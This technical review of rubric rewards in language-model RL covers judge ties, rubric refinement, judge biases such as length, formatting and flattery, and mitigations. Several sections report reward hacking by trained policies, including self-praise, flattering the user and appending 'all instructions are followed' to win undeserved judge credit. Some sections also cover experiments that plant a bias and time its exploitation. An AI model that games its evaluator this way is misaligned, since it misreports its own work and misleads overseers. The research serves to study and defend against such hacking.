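Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often ties occur during training. They examined 32,653 groups of eight answers from a Qwen3-8B policy. All eight answers received the same score in 24.5% of the groups, and that score was at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these ties. Their figures imply that groups with only high scores tied about 31% of the time, and other groups less than 5%. The average spread of scores within a group also shrank during training, from 0.073 to 0.064, even though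 the system kept revising its rubrics. The rubrics may not explain all of these ties. The judge, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, gave one overall score per answer and may have missed real differences. Eight correct solutions to a math problem may also deserve to tie.

The policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, but when the scores are almost tied, a single judging error can produce a misleading update. If 16 answers all deserve full marks and the judge wrongly denies one of them a single criterion, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. As real differences between answers disappear from the scores, the judge's random mistakes determine more of the updates.

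Zhang and colleagues measured how well rubrics order strong answers by comparing rubric scores with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone agreed with its choice on 66.2% of low-reward pairs but only 40.3% of high-reward pairs. The second figure is below 50% only because the team counted every tie as an error. If 40% of the high-reward pairs tied, the rubrics ordered 67% of the remaining pairs correctly. If only 20% tied, they ordered about half of the rest correctly, which is no better than chance. The share of ties matters because reversing a pair does more harm than tying it. Some drop in accuracy on high-reward pairs is unavoidable, since two strong answers usually differ less than two weak ones and GPT-4.1 probably chooses between them less consistently.

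### Refining a rubric by comparing strong answers

Comparing good answers with bad ones doesn't produce the criteria that rubrics lack for the best answers. *ARBOR* (2026) shows this for agents that learn to search for information. When all attempts in a group earn the same reward for their final answer, it uses rubric scores to separate them. Its rubrics come mainly from contrasts between successful and failed attempts. They reduced the number of tied groups by 54–61% where every attempt had failed, but by only 18–31% where every attempt had succeeded.

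Zhang and colleagues therefore compare strong answers with each other, a procedure they call Refinement-through-Differentiation. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, giving each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The judge scores every answer in a pool of off-policy answers with the current rubric.
2. The program picks the two answers with the highest scores.
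3. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, and looks for what separates them. It then revises the rubric to capture the difference, and may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
4. The program returns to the first step with the new rubric.

The judge rescores the whole pool each round, so an answer that reached the top two through a vague criterion can drop out once GPT-4.1 tightens that criterion.

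One example is a medical prompt about a girl with recurring pain at the inner corner of the eye who now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnosed a clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20, losing two points for omitting a medical disclaimer. Only one answer recommended urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion for this with weight 2. It also added one with weight 1 for mentioning that the clot could affect other cranial nerves. The new scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

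The new imaging criterion is specific and clinically important, but the scores in this example still depend heavily on the judge. The first answer received one point for mentioning other cranial nerves, although the printed version names only one nerve. It also received three points for linking the eye pain and the girl's use of decongestants to an infection, which the printed version doesn't do. Without those four points, it would score 21 and lose to the second answer. The printed answers may have been shortened, in which case the credit could be correct. If they are complete, a grading error caused the original tie, and a more careful judge would have separated the answers without a new criterion.

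Stronger answers lead to somewhat different rubric revisions. Zhang and colleagues compared the revisions GPT-4.1 made after reading a "great" pair of answers, both from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those it made after a "good" pair from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Good pairs accounted for 67% of the revisions that corrected mistakes in the rubric and 58% of those that removed redundancy. Great pairs accounted for 56% of the revisions that split a complex criterion into parts and 55% of those that raised standards of evidence. Most other types of revision were divided about evenly between the two.

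### Training on the refined rubrics

To test whether the refined rubrics train better policies, the team ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base with 5,000 medical prompts and 1,147 finance prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. GPT-4.1 again compared the results with Qwen3-8B. PRBench scores finance answers against criteria curated by experts, as HealthBench does for medical answers.

| Training | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
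|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 17.2% | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 25.8% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 22.2% |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% | 26.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 28.4% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% | 29.6% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 30.2% |

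With 1,000 medical test prompts, chance alone shifts a win rate in this range by about 1.4 points either way, not counting variation between training runs. One good pair therefore made no detectable difference on the medical prompts, but the rise from 21.7% to 34.4% is far too large to be chance. The full procedure also raised the win rate from 31.3% to 39.7% on one set of general prompts and from 29.7% to 35.1% on another.

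In health, rubrics clearly outperformed the reward model fitted to the starting model's answers only after several rounds of refinement. The policy trained with the initial rubrics had a lower win rate than the one trained with that reward model, 21.7% against 26.8%, and about the same HealthBench score.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, refined them and then chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues used the same model throughout so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the evaluator could not obscure the effect of the answers they compared. But a higher win rate may then partly reflect how much more fully the refined rubrics capture GPT-4.1's preferences. The two benchmarks, HealthBench and PRBench, are better evidence because their criteria come from outside the experiment. In the reward-model experiment, the win rate rose by about four points while the HealthBench score stayed flat.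 With refined rubrics, the HealthBench score rose by five points and the PRBench score by three. But both benchmarks also use rubrics, so these gains can't rule out that the policy became better at satisfying checklists in general.

The evidence for using diverse answers is weaker than the evidence for using strong ones. The diverse pool drew on 16 frontier models, including GPT-5 and o3, so its top two answers may have been better as well as more varied. In finance, switching to this pool raised the win rate by only 0.7 points.

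Accuracy at the top doesn't fully account for the results either. Four great pairs raised agreement with GPT-4.1 on high-reward pairs from 40.3% to 49.2%. The diverse pairs reached only 47.9%, yet produced the better policy on every measure in the table. The gap in accuracy may be noise, or accuracy on a fixed set of answers may poorly predict how a reward performs on the answers a policy later writes. Chen and colleagues found a much larger mismatch. A learned reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of choosing the better answer, while their own rubrics scored 49.2%. But the policy trained on the reward model was the weakest they compared, averaging 9.5 points below the one trained on their rubrics. They took the results for competing methods from earlier work, so differences in set-up may explain some of that gap.

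### Other ways to separate strong answers

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea on a larger scale, producing rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. A model first writes criteria from a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. A model then merges criteria proposed by several models. In the last stage, called difficulty evolution, a model uses two high-scoring answers to identify what makes an answer exceptional rather than just excellent. If a criterion checks whether code is correct, the model might add a stricter one that checks whether the code handles an edge case efficiently. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 criteria each on average, and even Qwen3-235B, a large and capable model, scores only about 0.6.

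The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base with rubrics from each stage, using gpt-oss-120B as the judge.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 writes them unaided | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With reference answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With criteria merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Comparing top answers added 1.2 points on HealthBench and 3.9 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. It was the most useful of the three stages on LLMEval-Med but not on HealthBench. Li, Zhao and colleagues also kept the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset but replaced the rubrics with their own, and the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. That comparison combines all three stages with newer rubric-writing models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of sharpening alone.

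Broad criteria can also be split without comparing top answers in this way. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly breaks a criterion into narrower ones and removes redundant ones. The method also adjusts the weights so that closely related criteria don't count the same quality more than once. *GenRubric* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when the scores of different answers spread out, because a criterion that every answer meets, or that none does, can't distinguish between them.

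Choosing criteria only by how much they spread the scores is risky, because a judge that answers at random also spreads them. *RAR^2* (2026) therefore keeps a criterion only if it separates answers and the judge applies it consistently, or if there is too little evidence to decide. This protects against random errors like the wrongly denied criterion in the group of 16, but it would not remove a criterion that the judge misreads the same way every time.

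Yazdani and colleagues leave the criteria alone and change how the verdicts combine into a reward. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which the probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply it distinguishes better answers from worse ones. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the prompt and the criterion's text. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, assuming a normal prior on quality. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore receive different rewards. Even with $a_j$ fixed at 1, the method separated 83.3% of such pairs on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts.

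A Qwen3.5-4B policy trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with the usual weighted total, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more among the hardest criteria in medicine and science. Each figure comes from a single training run. Since the measure is the share of criteria met, it doesn't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubric leaves out. The method also can't separate two answers that meet every criterion, because their verdicts are identical, so separating them requires a new or stricter criterion.

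### Decline after sharpening

Even the best rubrics, refined with four great and diverse pairs, only delayed over-optimization. The win rate still declined when Zhang and colleagues extended their health and finance runs. This is consistent with the accuracy figures, which show that the refined rubrics still scored both answers equally or scored GPT-4.1's preferred answer lower in about half of the high-reward pairs.

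The pool of answers is also fixed before training starts, whereas the policy's best answers keep changing. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that refining rubrics in advance cannot keep up, so they revise them during training. But when their system only sharpened criteria and did not repair those the policy had learned to exploit, the win rate still peaked and then fell. The peak came at around step 200, compared with around step 100 for fixed rubrics.

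## What do judges reward besides quality, and can it be corrected?

Sharper criteria help only to the extent that the judge's score depends on whether an answer meets them. A judge artifact is a feature that raises the score without being part of quality, such as padding, bold headings or a closing sentence that praises the answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues split the score into quality, bias and noise, and judge artifacts belong to the bias term. A feature can be an artifact on one prompt and part of quality on another. For example, headings add nothing to a two-line message to a friend, but readers of a long manual need them.

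### Why training enlarges a small bias

Suppose that 5% of the starting model's answers end with a sentence of self-praise, and that the sentence adds 0.05 to the judge's score. In a one-off evaluation, it raises the model's average score by 0.0025, which nobody would notice. If a feature is unrelated to quality, starts at frequency $p$ and earns a bonus $b$, the exponential weighting under a KL penalty raises its frequency to

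$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

With $\beta=0.02$, self-praise rises from 5% of answers to 39%, and with $\beta=0.01$ it reaches 89%. The judge's error on any single answer is still only 0.05, but the policy now benefits from it on almost every answer. Random noise doesn't grow in this way because no feature of the answer predicts it, so the policy can't learn to exploit it.

GRPO can react just as strongly to a much smaller bonus when the answers in a group otherwise tie. But a bias that raises every score in the group equally has no effect. Much of a judge's preference for text from its own model family should therefore cancel out during training, because all the answers in a group come from one policy, although the policy could still pick up individual phrases that the judge favours. The preference is more of a problem when someone uses the judge to compare models from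 different companies.

### How often artifacts change a verdict

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured 12 biases in 18 judges. They started from pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. To test a stylistic bias, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove the feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one, while keeping the content as similar as possible. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

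| Feature added to the worse answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.2% | 30.5% | 13.0% | 41.2% | 15.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 12.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| Flattering or agreeing with the user | 8.1% | 14.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 13.7% |
| Confident wording | 5.9% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 17.7% | 6.3% |
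| Emotional tone | 5.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Citations and appeals to authority | 3.1% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 3.6% |
| Specific numbers and technical terms | 1.7% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 7.9% |

The last column is a learned reward model, and the others are general language models prompted to judge. All five date from 2025. Length was the most harmful factor for o4-mini, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-8B, while formatting was the most harmful for Claude and Skywork.

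For the stronger judges, these percentages overstate the bias, because a judge sometimes reverses its verdict for unrelated reasons. Across all 12 tests, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became right, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for Qwen3-8B. However, the way the team filtered the pairs tends to lower the percentages. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer, which removed pairs that fooled Gemini and might have fooled other judges too. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained.

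A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of its sensitivity to artifacts. Two of the reward models chose the better answer in 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs, yet the artifacts reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's.

Two other artifacts, a judge's preference for particular words and its preference for text from its own model family, are harder to measure. To test for the first, researchers have to guess which words a judge might favour. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately building such a preference into a judge. Zhou and colleagues test for the second only indirectly. GPT-4o had both written and checked the answers they used to train judges, so they repeated the check with Qwen3-235B. The two models agreed on 83.7% of cases, and the team concluded that any bias towards GPT-4o's own text had little practical effect.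 The agreement rate isn't enough to establish this, because GPT-4o could have favoured its own text in all the cases where the models disagreed.

Judges in these tests also choose which of two answers is better overall, whereas a rubric judge often checks one criterion at a time. A precise criterion such as "names the required scan" should leave less room for style to influence the verdict than a vague one such as "explains the risk clearly".

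### Does length win by itself, or because of what it contains?

Length bias is the oldest of these findings. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that learned rewards rise with length and that the policies trained on them become verbose. Other researchers soon found that GPT-4, as a judge, also tended to prefer the longer of two comparable answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) treats Singhal and colleagues' result as the standard example of a spurious reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still describes exploiting writing style, above all length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

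However, longer answers can deserve higher scores, because they often contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts a 2024 analysis that separated the effect of the information in an answer from that of qualities unrelated to length, and concluded that long answers win mainly because of the information. If so, removing the whole effect of length from a score would also remove real differences in content.

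*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of answer pairs to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In the expansion pairs, the longer answer contains filler. In the truncation pairs, the shorter answer is missing part of the content. Three judges favoured the padded answer, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). On the truncation pairs, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they all recognised missing content, whether or not they rewarded padding.

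The length bias of learned reward models has also changed direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five models on grade-school mathematics, using concise and verbose versions of the correct answers. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, which is no better than guessing. The four newer models all did worse when the correct answer was verbose, with one falling from 81.2% to 56.2%. A developer who assumed the usual bias toward long answers and added a length penalty would have made these newer models less accurate.

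A rubric can reward longer answers even when the judge is not biased toward them. Gunjal and colleagues' prompt for writing rubrics includes a conciseness criterion only as an option, "if brevity is valued". A rubric may therefore have no criterion that penalises length, and the policy can gain reward by writing longer answers that cover more items.

Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers, though. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions, with seven or eight expert-written criteria per prompt. On the 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while average length fell by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733. The team used the same prompts to choose the best checkpoint, so the gain in score may be somewhat inflated. But the fall in length is large, and it shows that a policy can score higher by writing less when the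 criteria concern following instructions.

### What developers saw in rubric training

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge gave it undeserved credit. An answer earns 1 if the judge marks every criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so a statement that causes the judge to overlook a single failure can raise the reward from 0 to 1.

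*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour during the training of Rubicon, Ant Group's model for creative and emotionally sensitive writing. The policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, mostly in early training on a small number of skills. The team looked for recurring patterns in answers with unusually high rewards. Two of the patterns they singled out were praise for the user's question at the start of an answer and praise for the answer itself.

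Neither team published how often this happened. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported the frequency for Chinese creative writing in *Writing-Zero*, although their rewards came from preference models and not from rubrics written for each prompt. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B-Base with GRPO and a learned reward model that outputs a single number. They trained the other with a modified algorithm and a judge that writes principles and a critique before comparing two answers.

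| Training | Length compared with the supervised model | Share of text spent justifying the answer | Score on the team's own writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 10% | 3.31 |
| Single-number reward model | 150% | 22% | 2.83 |
| Judge that compares and critiques | 103% | 4% | 3.84 |

Calculated from the lengths in the paper, the policy trained on the single-number reward wrote 45% more than the one trained with the comparing judge. Explanations of how well the answer met the request made up about 62% of the difference, so much of what looked like length bias was self-praise. Some of this policy's text also became unreadable. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, compared with 8.29 for the better policy, apparently because the benchmark's judge also rewarded the same artifacts.

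The comparing judge was also less accurate than the other judge on fixed pairs of creative texts, at 57.5% against 64.7%, yet training with it produced the better writer. Here too, accuracy on existing answers failed to predict how a reward would behave in training. Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the judge, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from each. The advantage was also much smaller when both versions started from the supervised model. In a human comparison of 166 answers from those versions, the one trained with the comparing judge won 28, lost 18 and tied 120.

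Other stylistic habits are harder to trace to the reward. Huang and colleagues wanted Rubicon to sound less formulaic, and they print samples as evidence that it does. In one, a story about packing a suitcase, the trained model repeatedly defines an object by what it isn't, as in "not a symbol of return, but of release". The untrained model's story uses a similar contrast only once. One pair of samples isn't enough to show that the reward encouraged the habit, but the team's filter for praise would not have discouraged it.

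### Penalising length

The simplest correction subtracts points for length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) does this only after an answer passes a minimum length. The penalty then grows with each additional token until it reaches −1, where it stays. Short and medium answers lose nothing, so they have room for necessary detail. Lamparth and colleagues tested a penalty that starts with the first token:

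$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The difficulty with either version is choosing the size of the penalty. Suppose that a judge adds $g$ to the score for every 100 tokens, whatever they contain. A passage of $n$ hundred tokens that also meets a criterion worth $w$ changes the reward by

$$w-(\lambda-g)\,n$$

If $\lambda$ equals $g$, the penalty cancels the bias and the passage keeps its full value. But the differences between judges and tasks suggest that $g$ varies from prompt to prompt, so a developer who wants to stop padding everywhere must set $\lambda$ above the largest value of $g$. In the invented figures below, the judge adds 0.08 per 100 tokens on casual prompts and 0.02 on medical ones, and the penalty is 0.09 per 100 tokens on both. The medical passage explains to the person with the sudden headache why the scan can't wait, which is worth 0.10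 in the rubric.

| Passage added to the answer | Tokens | Length bonus | Credit for the criterion | Penalty | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding on a casual prompt | 100 | +0.080 | 0 | −0.090 | −0.010 |
| Full medical explanation | 150 | +0.030 | +0.100 | −0.135 | −0.005 |
| Brief medical explanation | 60 | +0.012 | +0.100 | −0.054 | +0.058 |

The penalty removes the padding, but it also means that including the full explanation lowers the total reward by 0.005. The policy will learn to shorten the explanation if 60 tokens are enough, and to leave it out if it needs 150. Although the loss is small, GRPO can enlarge it.

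Lamparth and colleagues found a drawback of this general kind when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model. They used no penalty, $\lambda=4$ or $\lambda=8$, with four runs for each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly on TriviaQA. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

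The team calls this reward bias substitution. Length and confident wording both raise the reward, so when the penalty discourages length, the policy uses more confident wording instead. Brevity alone may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. A short answer has less room for qualifications or reasoning, which could make a model sound more confident and be wrong more often. The multiple-choice result also fits this explanation, because choosing a letter takes little space.

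The penalties were also severe. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same reward model on other prompts, its scores for the better and worse answer in a pair differed by 9.15 on average. At $\lambda=4$, about 230 extra tokens would cancel a difference of that size, and at $\lambda=8$ about 115 would. A milder penalty might do less harm.

### Removing length from the reward model

A developer can instead try to remove the effect of length from the reward itself. ODIN (2024) separated length from quality in the part of the reward model that produces the score. Several later methods use a fixed set of answers to estimate how strongly the reward depends on length, then subtract length's contribution. In the version that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, a regression predicts the reward from several features at once, such as length, confidence and flattery. The corrected reward is the original reward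 minus the product of the length and its coefficient.

Researchers removed the length signal from the five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. The table gives the share of mathematics problems on which each model chose the correct answer before and after this change.

| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
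| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The correction made three of the newer models much more accurate when the correct answer was verbose and barely reduced their accuracy when it was concise. DeBERTa's accuracy fell below 50% in both cases, which suggests that it had been choosing mostly by length. The correction adapts to the direction of the bias, so unlike a fixed penalty, it also helps a model that undervalues long answers.

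A correction that works on a fixed set of answers may still fail in training. The regression is only guaranteed to remove the reward's linear dependence on length in the data used to fit it. During training, the policy writes different answers, in which length and reward may be related differently and other artifacts may raise the reward more than before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made quality worse. They examined 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out those failures. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward, then checking how length, confidence, flattery and correctness have changed.

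Length-adjusted evaluations have a related limit. AdapAlpaca, for example, compares answers with reference answers of similar length, which keeps a verbose model from winning a benchmark by padding but does not change the training reward.

### Criteria against self-praise

A more direct remedy is to add the artifact to the rubric as something an answer must avoid. He et al. added two criteria to every prompt. The first is that the response is clean, without oddities such as "very verbose self-evaluation", and the second is that its last sentence is complete. Because their reward requires every criterion to be met, failing either one reduces it to zero. If the reward were instead an average of ten equally weighted criteria, the same failure would lower it by only 0.1, and a policy could still gain from self-praise that won undeserved credit on two others.

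The same judge that was misled by self-praise also has to apply the new criteria. This can still work, because it is easier to notice that an answer praises itself than to check whether it follows every instruction. He et al. say that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that artifacts and overlong answers returned when they removed the criteria. They judged this by reading examples and give no rates.

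Huang and colleagues' remedy is a separate check that gives zero to any answer containing opening praise or self-evaluation, however good the rest of it is. They say this prevented sudden spikes in reward and allowed longer training runs, but they too publish no measurements of the effect.

A veto removes all reward from a response that breaks its rule, but does nothing about artifacts the rule doesn't cover. An otherwise excellent reply to an anxious user would lose all its reward for opening with "That's a good question". Yet the instructions explicitly allow "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", because it praises the topic rather than the question. A policy under pressure to flatter could switch to compliments of that kind. Developers also have to notice an artifact before they can write a rule against it, and Huang and colleagues found theirs only by studying runs that had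 already gone wrong.

### Training the judge to ignore artifacts

He and colleagues also trained the judge itself. Human experts marked which criteria each answer in a large set met and explained their decisions. The team fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on these judgements for about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding the judge for agreeing with the experts. Agreement, measured by the F1 score, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as for o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model. They interpret their results as showing that the trained judge was harder to exploit than the original. The main drawback is the expert labour required, and a judge with an F1 score of 0.728 still makes many mistakes that a policy could exploit.

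Zhou and colleagues trained the judge specifically to resist artifacts. GPT-4o wrote new answers that contained subtle errors but prominently displayed an artifact, and the judge had to prefer the correct answer that lacked the artifact. The table compares versions of one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. JudgeBench is a general test of whether a judge can choose the better answer.

| Judge's training | Correct verdicts reversed by artifacts | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with the artifact in the worse answer | JudgeBench |
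|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary preference data | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Artifact data added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

Adding the artifact data halved the share of reversed verdicts but lowered the JudgeBench score by 3.7 points. When the team increased the artifact data from a quarter of the amount of ordinary data to an equal amount, the share of reversed verdicts rose slightly, to 11.9%, and agreement on another general test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

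The fourth column shows that the judge did five points better when the worse answer contained an artifact, a result Zhou and colleagues don't discuss. A judge that ignored artifacts should do about equally well with and without them. This one may have learned to treat length, confidence or good formatting as signs of a bad answer, because in the artifact data they always were. Some of the difference could come from how the test pairs were filtered, since only pairs in which Gemini could still identify the better answer after the rewriting were kept. If the judge did overcorrect, a policy trained against it might learn to avoid useful headings and necessary detail, much as it would under an excessive length penalty. Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy with their judges, so the effect on training is unknown.

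Changing how a developer uses an existing judge takes fewer resources than retraining it, but the gains are unreliable. *Judging the Judges* tried 20 combinations of judge and mitigation strategy on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, and only two improvements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that removes opportunities for bias. Programs check the criteria they can, such as word limits, and the judge sees only the material it needs for each remaining criterion. Tone can't affect a program's word count, and a closing boast can't influence a verdict if the judge never reads it. The method doesn't help with criteria such as "the explanation is easy to follow", which require the judge to read the whole answer.

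## Which judge bias will a model exploit first, and how fast?

The developers in the previous section discovered judge artifacts only after runs had gone wrong. Such runs are hard to learn from because a real judge has several artifacts at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added one bias of known size to a judge and recorded when the policy began to exploit it.

### A judge with a planted bias

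Their test environment, CHERRL, grades every answer with two judges. The first scores the answer against the rubric in the usual way. The second checks only whether the answer has one particular feature. The policy trains on the combination

$$r_{\text{proxy}}=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. In the main runs $\alpha$ was 0.5. The clean score lies between 0 and 1, so the bonus is worth half the entire scale, ten times the self-praise bonus in the previous section's example. Because the program stores both parts, the team could follow quality and bias separately.

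The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The two datasets were VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. The four planted biases favoured particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. Each bias had a separate run on each dataset, for eight runs in total.

The "clean" score still comes from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and reflects whatever biases that model already has. When two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by the same rubrics, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. An error of that size could hide a small change in quality, but it doesn't affect the measurement of the planted bias, because the difference between the proxy and clean scores is exactly the bonus.

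Onset is the step at which two signals have both passed their thresholds. The first signal is the average gap between the proxy and clean scores. With $\alpha=0.5$, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn the bonus. The second is the share of top-scoring answers (those with a proxy score of at least 0.99) in which a text-matching rule detects the feature. The team tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result as the onset. The second threshold is easier to pass than it looks because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as top-scoring, compared with 0.99 for an answer without it.

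Six of the eight runs led to exploitation. The policy never exploited warm closings on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench. The team suggests this is probably because it so rarely wrote them in those two runs.

### Do features of good answers spread sooner?

Wang and colleagues expected a policy to find a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, counting an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

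$$\text{OR}=\frac{\text{odds of the feature among successful answers}}{\text{odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers}}$$

If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the odds ratio would be 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Dataset | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
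|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio goes with an earlier onset. A plausible explanation is that GRPO reinforces the closing phrases of answers that earn high clean scores, even before the bonus has had much effect. A feature found mostly in poor answers also earns the bonus, but those answers' lower clean scores offset part of it.

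Six points are weak evidence, though. If onset had nothing to do with the odds ratio, both datasets would still show the predicted order by chance one time in 36. The team says that the pattern also holds with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but in its own figures the pattern fails when the two datasets are compared. With a bonus of 1.0, for example, the fixed layout on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.95 and an onset of 262, while the favoured words on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.87, and a much earlier onset, 70.

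The timing of the measurement may also exaggerate the link. In the warm-closing run, onset came eight steps after the 60-step window ended, so the feature was probably already spreading during the window. Clean scores were probably rising too. Two quantities that rise together look associated even if neither affects the other, and this would raise the odds ratio most in the runs with the earliest onsets.

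The association also seems too weak to explain why onset came at step 478 in one run and step 68 in another. If half of the answers without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of answers with it do. If a success scores 0.5 more than a failure, answers with self-praise have a clean score about 0.08 lower on average, which is small next to a bonus of 0.5. Differences in how often the policy wrote each feature at the start could have mattered more.

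Separate experiments on arithmetic support the idea that starting frequency and the link to good answers both matter. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) graded answers with a program that accepted correct answers and any answer containing a chosen trigger phrase. For each trigger, they calculated how much better or worse than average the answers containing it really were. Common triggers that went with correct answers stalled progress, and common triggers that went with wrong answers made performance collapse. Rare triggers spread only if they went with correct answers.

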